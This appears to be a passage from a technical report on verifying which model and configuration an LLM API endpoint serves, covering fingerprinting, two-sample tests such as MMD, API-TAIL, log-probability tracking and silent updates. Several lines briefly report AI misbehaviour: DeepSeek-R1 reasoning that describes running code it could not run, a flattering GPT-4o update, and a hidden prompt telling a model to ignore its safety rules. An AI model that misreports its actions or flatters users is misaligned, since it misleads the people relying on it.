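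A classifier uses these properties to estimate which known configuration produced each sequence, then combines its estimates across all queries. It picks the base model first, then the configuration. This works because one symbol is usually much more likely than the other before the random draw. When the researchers checked the probabilities inside the models, those of the two symbols were generally within a factor of two of each other less than a quarter of the time.

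The 237 configurations in the test came from 25 open models and differed in temperature, system prompt and quantization. Accuracy rose from 60% with eight queries to 77% with 32 and 83% with 64. LLMmap, retrained for the same task, reached 33%.

In most of its errors, FLIPS identified the right model but the wrong configuration. It confused system prompts 25% as often as random guessing would, and base models 1% as often. It was best at recognizing prompts that changed the model's behavior a lot. It recognized a prompt that told the model to act as an "evil trusted confidant" 86% of the time. For two prompts that differed only in describing the user as conservative or liberal, the rates were 57% and 55%.

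These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version reported 96% accuracy with eight queries, a figure Parikh still cites. Some NIST tests give no result for certain sequences, and the original code filled each gap with an average for that configuration. The researchers had calculated these averages before separating the training and test data, so the filled-in values revealed the right answers. Without this leak, the original method was right only 24.6% of the time, and the researchers redesigned it to get the current results.

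### From an endpoint to a finished product

Bruckner fixed the system prompt and turned reasoning off. A customer of the invented bank can't do either, so the error rates above don't apply to the bank's chatbot.

Bruckner did not test hidden system prompts. Parikh tested two very short ones on 14 models, asking each of 31 questions twice. Accuracy was 98% with no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." A bank's instructions would be much longer and would restrict what the chatbot can discuss, so they would probably lower accuracy further. FLIPS can't identify the exact configuration if the bank's prompt isn't in its library, although it may still find the right base model.

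In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect copied system prompts rather than base models. On one task with short, structured answers, adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone cut their detection score from 0.978 to 0.547, barely above chance. Adding such a sentence may have less effect on identifying a base model, but the result shows how easily short answers can change.

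Even an endpoint may add text or use settings that the tester didn't choose. When Parikh sent Grok 4.7 a one-line question through OpenRouter, he was billed for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. In the census, the variety of answers from 47 of 105 models didn't change when Parikh requested temperature zero, so those models had apparently ignored the setting.

Turning off a model's reasoning can make its answers look like another model's. In the audit, an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 gave answers like those of the earlier Kimi K2. When Parikh turned reasoning off at other Kimi K2.5 endpoints, the three that returned usable answers also looked like Kimi K2. The suspicious endpoint was probably serving the right model without reasoning, though the answers alone can't rule out the older model. Recording each known model both with and without reasoning would help,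 but wouldn't distinguish Kimi K2.5 without reasoning from Kimi K2. Bruckner avoided the problem by excluding models whose reasoning can't be turned off, which leaves out some models a customer might well be using.

A product may also refuse to answer. Only 2.4% of Bruckner's replies were unusable, but the bank's chatbot might decline every question about cheeses and poets, leaving the tester with no frequencies to compare. Questions that suit the product might work better. The tester could ask the bank's chatbot for an example of a savings goal, but would first have to put the same question to every candidate model.

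Long replies are less of a problem if the tester can pick out the answer. Parikh repeated the census without asking for one-word answers and took the first answer each reply settled on. Oak was still the most common tree, in 95% of replies. But the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, and ranking the models by how unusual their answers were gave an order only moderately similar to the original. So the tester should collect the known models' answers in the same format as the product's replies.

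Each question also needs a fresh conversation. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier picks from 0 to 9, it spread its choices much more evenly, although it still tended to avoid numbers close to its last pick. A tester who asked the bank's chatbot for 30 numbers in one chat would see much less of its usual preference for certain numbers.

If the product can run code, it may get its number from a real random-number generator, and the frequencies then reflect the generator rather than the model. Evenly spread answers are a warning sign of this, and Richardeau and colleagues point out that the NIST tests would detect genuinely random sequences. The model's own account of how it chose isn't reliable. In more than 60% of the DeepSeek-R1 replies that Coronado-Blázquez collected, the model's reasoning suggested using a Python random-number function. The reasoning often described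 running the code, which the model had no way to do. Asking for a cheese or a poet instead of a number reduces the risk, because the product is less likely to use a random-number generator for those.

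## Model Equality Testing: does the endpoint serve the model it claims?

Counting works for one-word answers because the same few answers recur. If a tester asks for a paragraph 100 times, a model may never write the same one twice, so there are no frequencies to compare. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to compare longer replies. This is verification, so it needs a reference model but no library.

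### Comparing two sets of replies

Suppose the invented bank rents its model from a supplier, who says it is Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can download that model's weights, so the bank can run its own reference copy. It sends the same prompts to the copy and to the supplier's endpoint, with the same temperature and length limit, and collects two sets of replies. Let P be the distribution of replies from the reference copy and Q the distribution from the endpoint. The *null hypothesis*, H₀, is that the two are the same:

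H₀: P = Q

H₁: P ≠ Q

A *two-sample test* rejects H₀ when the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. The bank chooses in advance the false alarm rate it will tolerate, commonly 5%. The test's *power* is the chance that it rejects H₀ when the distributions differ, so a test with 80% power has a false negative rate of 20%.

For a closed model such as Claude, P would come from the developer's official endpoint. To detect changes in an endpoint over time, P would come from that endpoint's earlier replies.

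Gao and colleagues point out that simpler audits, which compare two models' benchmark scores, usually record only each model's top-ranked answer to short questions. These audits miss changes in the less likely answers and in the long texts that many customers want.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test uses a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two replies are. The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. It is based on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ.

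k(y, z) = number of positions i where yᵢ = zᵢ

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, uses this kernel to compare the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two separate replies from the reference, q and q′ are two from the endpoint, and E means the average. If both sets come from the same distribution, an endpoint reply resembles a reference reply as much as two reference replies resemble each other, and the MMD is zero. With many prompts, the test compares only replies to the same prompt, then averages over the prompts.

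Suppose the prompt is "Name three colours", and each source gives four replies of three tokens:

| Reference copy | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| red blue green | blue red green |
| red blue green | blue red green |
| red blue green | blue red green |
| red blue yellow | blue red yellow |

On average, two reference replies match in 2.5 positions, and so do two endpoint replies. A reference reply and an endpoint reply match in only 0.625 positions on average, because their first two colours never agree. The estimated MMD is therefore 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 3.75.

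A *permutation test* shows whether 3.75 is large. If H₀ is true, it makes no difference which source a reply came from, so the tester can divide the eight replies into two new groups of four and recalculate the MMD. There are 70 ways to divide them. The original division and its mirror image score 3.75, and the rest score at most 0.83. Chance alone would produce a score this high in 2 of 70 cases, or 2.9%, so the test rejects H₀ at the 5% level.

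Real samples can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so the software shuffles the replies at random, perhaps 500 times, and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead set the threshold using the scores of 1,000 pairs of samples drawn from the reference model. Shuffling gave similar results.

The kernel compares each position separately, so it can't detect some differences between models. Suppose one model answers "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another picks each of its two colours independently, with red and blue equally likely. Both have red in each position half the time, so the MMD is zero although the models clearly differ. A kernel that counted only identical replies would detect this difference with enough samples, but it has little power with small samples of long text,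 where no two replies may be identical.

### How much the test can detect

Gao and colleagues tested their method on models they had altered themselves. For each model, they compared the original with versions stored at 8-bit and 4-bit precision and with a version whose output carried a watermark. They asked each version to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, ten times per passage, for up to 50 tokens. The table shows how often the test rejected H₀ for some of these models. In the last column the model was unchanged, so every rejection was a false alarm.

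| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The median power against these changes was 77.4%, but the table shows that power varied widely between models. The test nearly always detected 8-bit storage in Llama-3.1 70B but did no better than chance for Gemma-2 9B. Power also depended on the prompts. For Llama-3 8B, power against the 8-bit version was 11% with English passages alone and 100% with French ones alone.

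The test detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. It always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but detected swaps within the Llama family between 53% and 100% of the time. Collecting more replies greatly raised the detection rate. For example, when comparing characters instead of tokens, as a tester must if the endpoint returns only text, the test detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B 38% of the time with ten replies per passage and 100% of the time with 50.

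### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. They compared each endpoint with the model run at full 32-bit precision and at the common 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Each test cost at most a dollar in queries.

Model Equality Testing flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. The researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

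Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as Llama-3 8B was from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the sample replies suggest a cause other than a different model. When asked to continue a passage about a book, the reference gave a different publisher or year from one reply to the next, while three Perplexity replies all gave the same publisher and year. Gao and colleagues read this as a sign of less varied output. A lower temperature than they had requested could reduce variety even with the right weights, and in their simulations the test distinguished a temperature of 0.5 from 1 every time.

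A flagged endpoint didn't always give worse answers. On a set of programming problems, Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% at full precision and 68% through Fireworks, whose endpoint the test flagged. It solved 26% through Groq, which the test also flagged. These results are from 2024 and don't describe the companies' current services.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt many times, which costs money and gives a provider a pattern to look for. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt only once. The prompts can be ordinary user requests, and the tester repeats them on a local copy of the model instead.

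For each of 100 prompts, the tester collects one reply from the endpoint and generates 100 with the local copy. The copy is then used to score all 101 replies. At each point in a reply, it ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appeared, so a reply with many unlikely tokens scores high. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, and this one best separated a model from its altered versions.

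The endpoint's rank, r, is the share of the local replies that score lower than its reply, with ties broken at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply comes from the same distribution as the local replies and is equally likely to land anywhere in their ordering, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the endpoint's model produces words to which the local copy assigns low probability, too many ranks will be near 1.

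The *Cramér–von Mises test* measures how uneven the ranks are. It sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and compares each with the value it would have if the spacing were perfect:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, the ideal ranks are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45.

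Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD at the same number of queries. They varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, their test's average power was between 39% and 64%, and MMD's was between 21% and 63%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Both detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

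The choice of measure changed the result for one real endpoint. Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B failed the MMD test every time, but the rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each reply. This moved every later character one place left, so a comparison by position found few matches. When they put the space back, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

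The rank test requires generating 10,000 replies locally for each audit. It also requires the model's weights, so a customer can't use it to check an endpoint that sells Claude or GPT.

### What counts as the same model

Rounding alone makes H₀ strictly false for almost every honest provider. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. The rounding also depends on the type of graphics chip and on how the work is divided among chips.

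These effects are often too small for the tests to detect. When Zhu and colleagues moved their models from one type of Nvidia chip to another, their test wrongly flagged the unchanged model as different in at most 9.4% of trials, not far above the 5% false-positive rate they had set.

The choice of serving software can matter much more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same chip, at temperature zero, with six programs for running language models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78% of a set of school maths problems with the standard research software and 62% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. For Qwen3 30B, the best and worst programs were less than 0.1 percentage points apart on the same problems. Pape and colleagues traced such gaps partly to rounding and partly to differing default settings. A provider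 could therefore serve the promised weights and still give customers a noticeably worse product.

Whether a provider serves the model it claims depends on what the claim covers. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a combination of the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the sampling and serving settings, and the handling of features such as tool calls. It compares six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's official endpoint, using 600 one-token requests per host. A second sample from the official endpoint passed, and all six hosts failed. One of the six was labelled as an 8-bit version, so a customer who had read the label might not have felt misled.

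Karvonen and colleagues faced this kind of choice in their own experiments. When they defined a range of acceptable variation for Qwen3-30B, they left out one common program because it differed from the others by about as much as a form of quantization they were trying to detect. Accepting the program would have meant accepting the quantization too. They conclude that users must decide for themselves which differences to tolerate.

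If an honest provider's settings differ even slightly from the reference, collecting more data makes the difference easier to detect and pushes the false alarm rate towards 100%. When Lu and colleagues compared honest coding agents with a single reference set-up, quadrupling the audit's size raised the average false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

Across all permitted set-ups, Gao and colleagues' test kept false alarms to its stated 5% in only one of 18 experiments, and the rank test did so in none of 13, though neither was designed for coding agents. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) found that the effect of changing settings varies from model to model.

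One possible remedy is to measure something that settings affect less. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. The rationale is that a new system prompt will change a model's wording but need not change its choice of tool. Yet in Lu and colleagues' experiments, this test wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default set-up.

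Another remedy is to recalibrate the test's threshold so that every permitted set-up passes. When Lu and colleagues did this to the MMD test, it still distinguished five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5, from every substitute they tried. But it did worse than chance at distinguishing Qwen3.5-27B from a version with its safety refusals removed.

### API-TAIL: testing against many legitimate set-ups

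*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a test that allows for legitimate differences in how providers run a model. Its null hypothesis is that *some* legitimate set-up of the claimed model produced the replies. The idea is that a provider's settings shift all the replies in a similar way, whereas occasionally substituting another model adds a few odd replies to an otherwise normal batch.

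The tester runs the claimed model on each reply and records how surprising it finds each token. The *surprisal* s of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. The model's probabilities also give the average surprisal to expect at that position, H, and its variance, σ². Adding over the whole reply gives one score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Suppose the model gives one token a 90% chance and another a 10% chance at every position of a 30-token reply. On average, a reply would contain three of the unlikely tokens. A reply with three has z = 0, and one with eight has z = 3.04. Mei and colleagues count a reply as atypical when z is above 3.

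A high temperature also produces more unlikely words, so without a correction an honest provider could look dishonest. The tester recalculates all the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero. This *effective temperature* may differ from the provider's real setting because it compensates for anything that made the whole batch more or less predictable, including some of the effect of a system prompt, but replies from another model should still stand out.

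Some settings, such as the penalty many providers apply to discourage the model from repeating words, don't behave like a change in temperature. So the tester also generates replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, with various temperatures, penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt. For each set-up, they find the count of atypical replies that batches from that set-up exceed only 5% of the time. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold. In batches of 200 it was between five and eight, whereas a perfect bell curve would put fewer than one reply in 200 above 3.

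Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they believed served the advertised model, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B. They used short replies with fixed settings and longer ones with each provider's default settings. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. The test had to include the penalties, because without them it flagged the Qwen developer's official endpoint 26.9% of the time, compared with at most 3.5% with them. The researchers judged the endpoints from the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked, so they can't be certain that all 26 served the advertised model.

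To measure power, they replaced a tenth of the replies in each batch of 200 with replies from another model. Some of the results were:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
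| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and reply length. The previous release of the same model was the hardest to detect. On average, only 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. For short Qwen replies, the threshold was seven, so about eight of those 20 must look atypical for the test to detect the substitution, and a closely related model may not produce that many. With longer replies from the developer's own copy of Qwen3.6-27B, power stayed at or below 7% even with 400 requests, or with a quarter of the replies replaced.

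Versions of the MMD and rank tests calibrated on the same set-ups detected none of the 10% mixtures in the short-reply tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MMD, because the budget of 200 requests allowed only two replies per prompt, while Gao and colleagues used ten. But MMD also detected nothing in a separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt. An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in queries and takes a few minutes on one graphics chip. Like the rank test, it needs the claimed model's weights.

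The list of legitimate set-ups determines what the test can find. Mei and colleagues included some 4-bit versions, and endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights almost always passed when replies were short. Lu and colleagues instead counted the official 4-bit release of Qwen3.5-27B as a substitute. A buyer paying for higher precision would need to remove the 4-bit versions from Mei and colleagues' list and recalculate the threshold.

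### Acting on a result

If the test rejects the supplier's endpoint, the bank knows that the replies differ from those of its reference, or from those of every set-up on its list, by more than chance should allow. *KBF* (2026), which describes another test of this kind, defines a rejection as "inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the tested conditions". A rejection doesn't show that the supplier is using a different model, or identify that model if it is. A wrong temperature, a hidden system prompt or a missing space can be enough to cause one. In Mei and colleagues' study, the test flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. That provider's documentation stated that it adds its own system prompt.

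The bank should then look for the cause. It can read the replies side by side, check token counts, and repeat the comparison with its own copy at a lower temperature or precision. If the endpoint's replies match the 4-bit copy, quantization is the likely explanation. If they match none of the altered copies, the bank can use an identification method with a library of other models. It should also ask the supplier, who may know of a harmless reason.

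If the endpoint passes, how much the bank learns depends on the test's power. Suppose the bank thought there was a 20% chance that the supplier was diverting a tenth of requests, and it ran API-TAIL on 200 short replies. If the suspected substitute is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a pass makes diversion very unlikely. If it is the previous Qwen release from the outside host, a pass lowers the chance only from 20% to about 15%, because the test misses that substitution two times in three.

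A pass also covers only the prompts the bank sent and the period in which it sent them. The bank can make the test more representative by sending its customers' real questions, with personal details removed, over several days.

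## Detecting that the model behind an unchanged name has changed

If the bank rents a closed model instead of Llama, even the developer's official endpoint is an uncertain reference, because the developer may have updated, compressed or reconfigured the model without changing its name. To detect such a change, the bank has to compare today's replies with ones it saved beforehand.

Some names are meant to switch to newer models. DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has repeatedly replaced the model behind it, and Anthropic and Google also have such names. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how nine developers document these changes. All nine also offer dated or numbered names, but only two publish a list of which version each changing name currently points to. None lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one described in its safety documents.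 Abraham and Bucknall call an update *silent* if the provider doesn't disclose what changed, in which version and when.

One way to look for such updates is to compare simple properties of long replies. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as word count and positivity. To compare the results, they used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of last month's replies had under 100 words and 55% of this month's do, the gap at that length is 15 percentage points.

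The researchers mixed texts from two older OpenAI models to see how small a change they could detect. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count alone distinguished 97% of pairs in which the newer model's share differed by three percentage points, but none in which it differed by two. A complete switch is much easier to detect, but the method still needs thousands of texts for each check, which is a lot for a bank that wants to check every hour.

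### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Endpoints that return log-probabilities give the tester several precise numbers per query instead of one word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers in a very cheap test. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20. These values vary slightly between requests even when the model is unchanged, because of the rounding effects that also make replies differ at temperature zero. The tester therefore repeats the query and averages the values for each token.

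With invented numbers and only three tokens, the comparison might look like this:

| First token of the reply | Average in May | Average in June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.52 | −0.55 | 0.03 |
| X | −1.31 | −1.22 | 0.09 |
| The | −2.40 | −2.46 | 0.06 |

If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here S is 0.06. A permutation test, like the one for comparing two sets of replies, shows whether that is unusual. If shuffling the May and June readings mostly gives values of S around 0.01, the model or something around it has almost certainly changed. If shuffling often gives values above 0.1, the difference is noise. When a token is missing from a reported list, the method assigns it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

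Chauvin and colleagues tried this on five open models, each with 58 altered versions. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of the weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The annual costs below assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
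| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be removed. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

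The main drawback is that few endpoints return log-probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues queried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, only 23% did. Providers can also stop accepting requests for such short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

### Border inputs

The same research group then achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, B3IT, which relies on *border inputs*. These are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

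Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are in contention, and A's logit is higher by a gap g. At temperature T, the model chooses A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

Now suppose an update shifts the gap by 0.05 in B's favour. On a border input with a gap of 0.01, B moves ahead by 0.04. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 3, A still leads by 2.95. The table shows the chance of A before and after the update:

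| Temperature | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% → 49.0% | 95.3% → 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% → 40.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% → 1.8% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need more than 10,000 replies to detect the shift reliably, even on the border input. At 0.01, three replies are nearly enough, because the chance that all three are B rises from 2% before the update to about 95% after it. On the ordinary prompt, the tester would see A every time, both before and after the update.

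This happens because a small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p)/T times as much. For an exact tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature, so the effect grows without limit as the temperature T falls. For a gap of 3, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T grows, so the effect shrinks to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of tied tokens.

Computers store logits at limited precision, which makes some of them equal. Exact ties would otherwise be extremely rare, since logits can take so many values. When logits tie, rounding differences between requests can change which token the model picks.

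To find these prompts, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries will produce both 75% of the time. The tester picks five of the kept prompts, sends each one 50 times to record the usual mix of answers, and then sends each one three times per check.

In their experiments, the researchers calculated how far the new token frequencies were from the old ones, using half the sum of the absolute differences, and averaged this over the five prompts. For evenly balanced prompts, the average is about 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if each prompt now always gets only one of its two old answers. A simpler rule would report a change whenever a token appeared in one set of answers and not the other. With five evenly balanced prompts and three replies to each, that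 rule would give a false alarm in about three checks out of four, because the three replies to a prompt are all the same a quarter of the time.

On nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

The researchers found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method doesn't work if the endpoint hides the start of the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. Border inputs also rarely carry over from one model to another, so the tester may need to find new ones after a change. A customer at the bank's chat window can't set the temperature, so these checks are practical only for the bank.

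### Changes on commercial endpoints

A monitor that checks an endpoint every hour makes 8,760 checks a year, so even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint. Both methods therefore needed much stricter rules for real endpoints than one might expect from the laboratory results.

In their log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the listed tokens had typically become about 2.7 times more or less likely, a large shift. They followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for varying periods over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. These figures probably leave out many smaller changes, and nobody has confirmed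 the 37. Of the providers the researchers contacted, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, and the change at one of them matches an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who hadn't read the changelog could have been using a model twice the size without knowing it. The four-day rule reduces false alarms, but it could also miss a short-lived change like the overly flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed within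 four days.

Another solution is to add up evidence over many checks. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that sends 800 short requests at each check, using the same set of prompts, and compares the meaning of the replies with a baseline. It reports a change when the total evidence from successive checks passes a threshold. In tests, it detected a switch to a new model, new serving software or 8-bit storage at the next check, but it took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The prompts don't depend on the model, so the tester can keep using them after a change. However, each check takes over 50 times as many requests as B3IT's 15.

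### Does the name still mean the same thing?

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that these changes matter even when the provider believes it has replaced nothing. Researchers who report that a model refuses some dangerous request are claiming both that the system they tested refused and that people who use the same model name today will reach that system. A careful experiment can establish the first claim without supporting the second. If later researchers get a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong, their own method differed, or the system had changed. A regulator who certified the model has a similar problem, and must either repeat the audit on a schedule or accept that the certificate may no longer apply.

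Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem because a file has a *hash*, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file does. A model's name isn't computed from the model, so it can stay the same when the model changes. The provider may not know about the change either. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

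The argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much has to change before a finding no longer applies. Ristea and Mavroudis say that a name fails if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they don't define what is material. Their evidence comes from OpenAI's configuration identifiers. The dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 of them in two months of 2026, yet log-probability tracking had found no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025. The periods don't overlap and the tracking would have missed small shifts, but the contrast suggests that many configuration changes have little effect on replies. It seems more useful to ask whether the model behind a name still behaves the same way than whether every server setting is the same.

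There is also a good case for letting providers update freely. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery by making another change under the same name, and a rule that froze the model until someone re-evaluated it would have prolonged the flattery. Providers need to respond quickly when users find a new way around a model's safety training. They also need to replace broken hardware and balance server load. Many customers never test a model and want only the best current version.

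Most of these points support a developer's right to change a model but not to hide the change. A developer can offer one name whose underlying version changes and another whose version stays fixed, and publish which version the first name currently leads to. Deciding which changes to announce is harder. Chauvin and colleagues think providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. But in November 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change at nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the open model Kimi K2, and their monitor typically runs every few hours. If the company had announced each change, customers would soon have stopped reading the announcements. Abraham and Bucknall would instead require disclosure or a new evaluation only after certain triggers, such as a new capability, a measured drift in behavior, or a change to particular components. This is more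 practical, but someone still has to decide how much drift is enough to trigger the requirement.

### What a detected change leaves open

A tester can't tell from an alarm alone what caused the change. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the hosting company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware provider. From the outside, this could have looked like a new model or a cheaper, compressed version. The alarm's date helps, because the tester can look for a matching changelog entry or ask the provider about that day.

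An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse. A rise from 27% to 30% in the chance of one reply to the letter "x" doesn't measure the quality of the bank's answers. Even a measure with an obvious meaning can move in a surprising direction. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to the system prompt telling it to ignore a statement that it was "the brightest and happiest LLM ever". The reviews' average positivity fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. A tester who saw only the scores might have guessed that someone had told the model to be more negative.

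The size of the signal is a poor guide to whether users will notice a change. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study seems to have been cosmetic: the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because the provider had altered how the tokenizer displayed them. But a provider could shorten its replies at busy times without affecting the first token. A new filter that blocks questions about loans would also leave the reply to "x" unchanged, though the bank's customers would notice it immediately.

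The bank could therefore use a cheap monitor to decide when to run a more expensive test. It might keep 200 customer questions with correct answers written by its staff, and put these questions to the model again after each alarm. It should also do this occasionally without an alarm, in case the monitor has missed a change.

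## IRIS: products that divide requests among models or chain them

All the checks so far are easiest to interpret when one model answers every request, but many products use several. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name "GPT-5" in ChatGPT referred to a main model, a reasoning model and smaller versions of both, with a router choosing among them. The next month, OpenAI was testing another router that could send a single message to a different model when a conversation turned to emotional topics. The Decoder noted that users were not told about the switch. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

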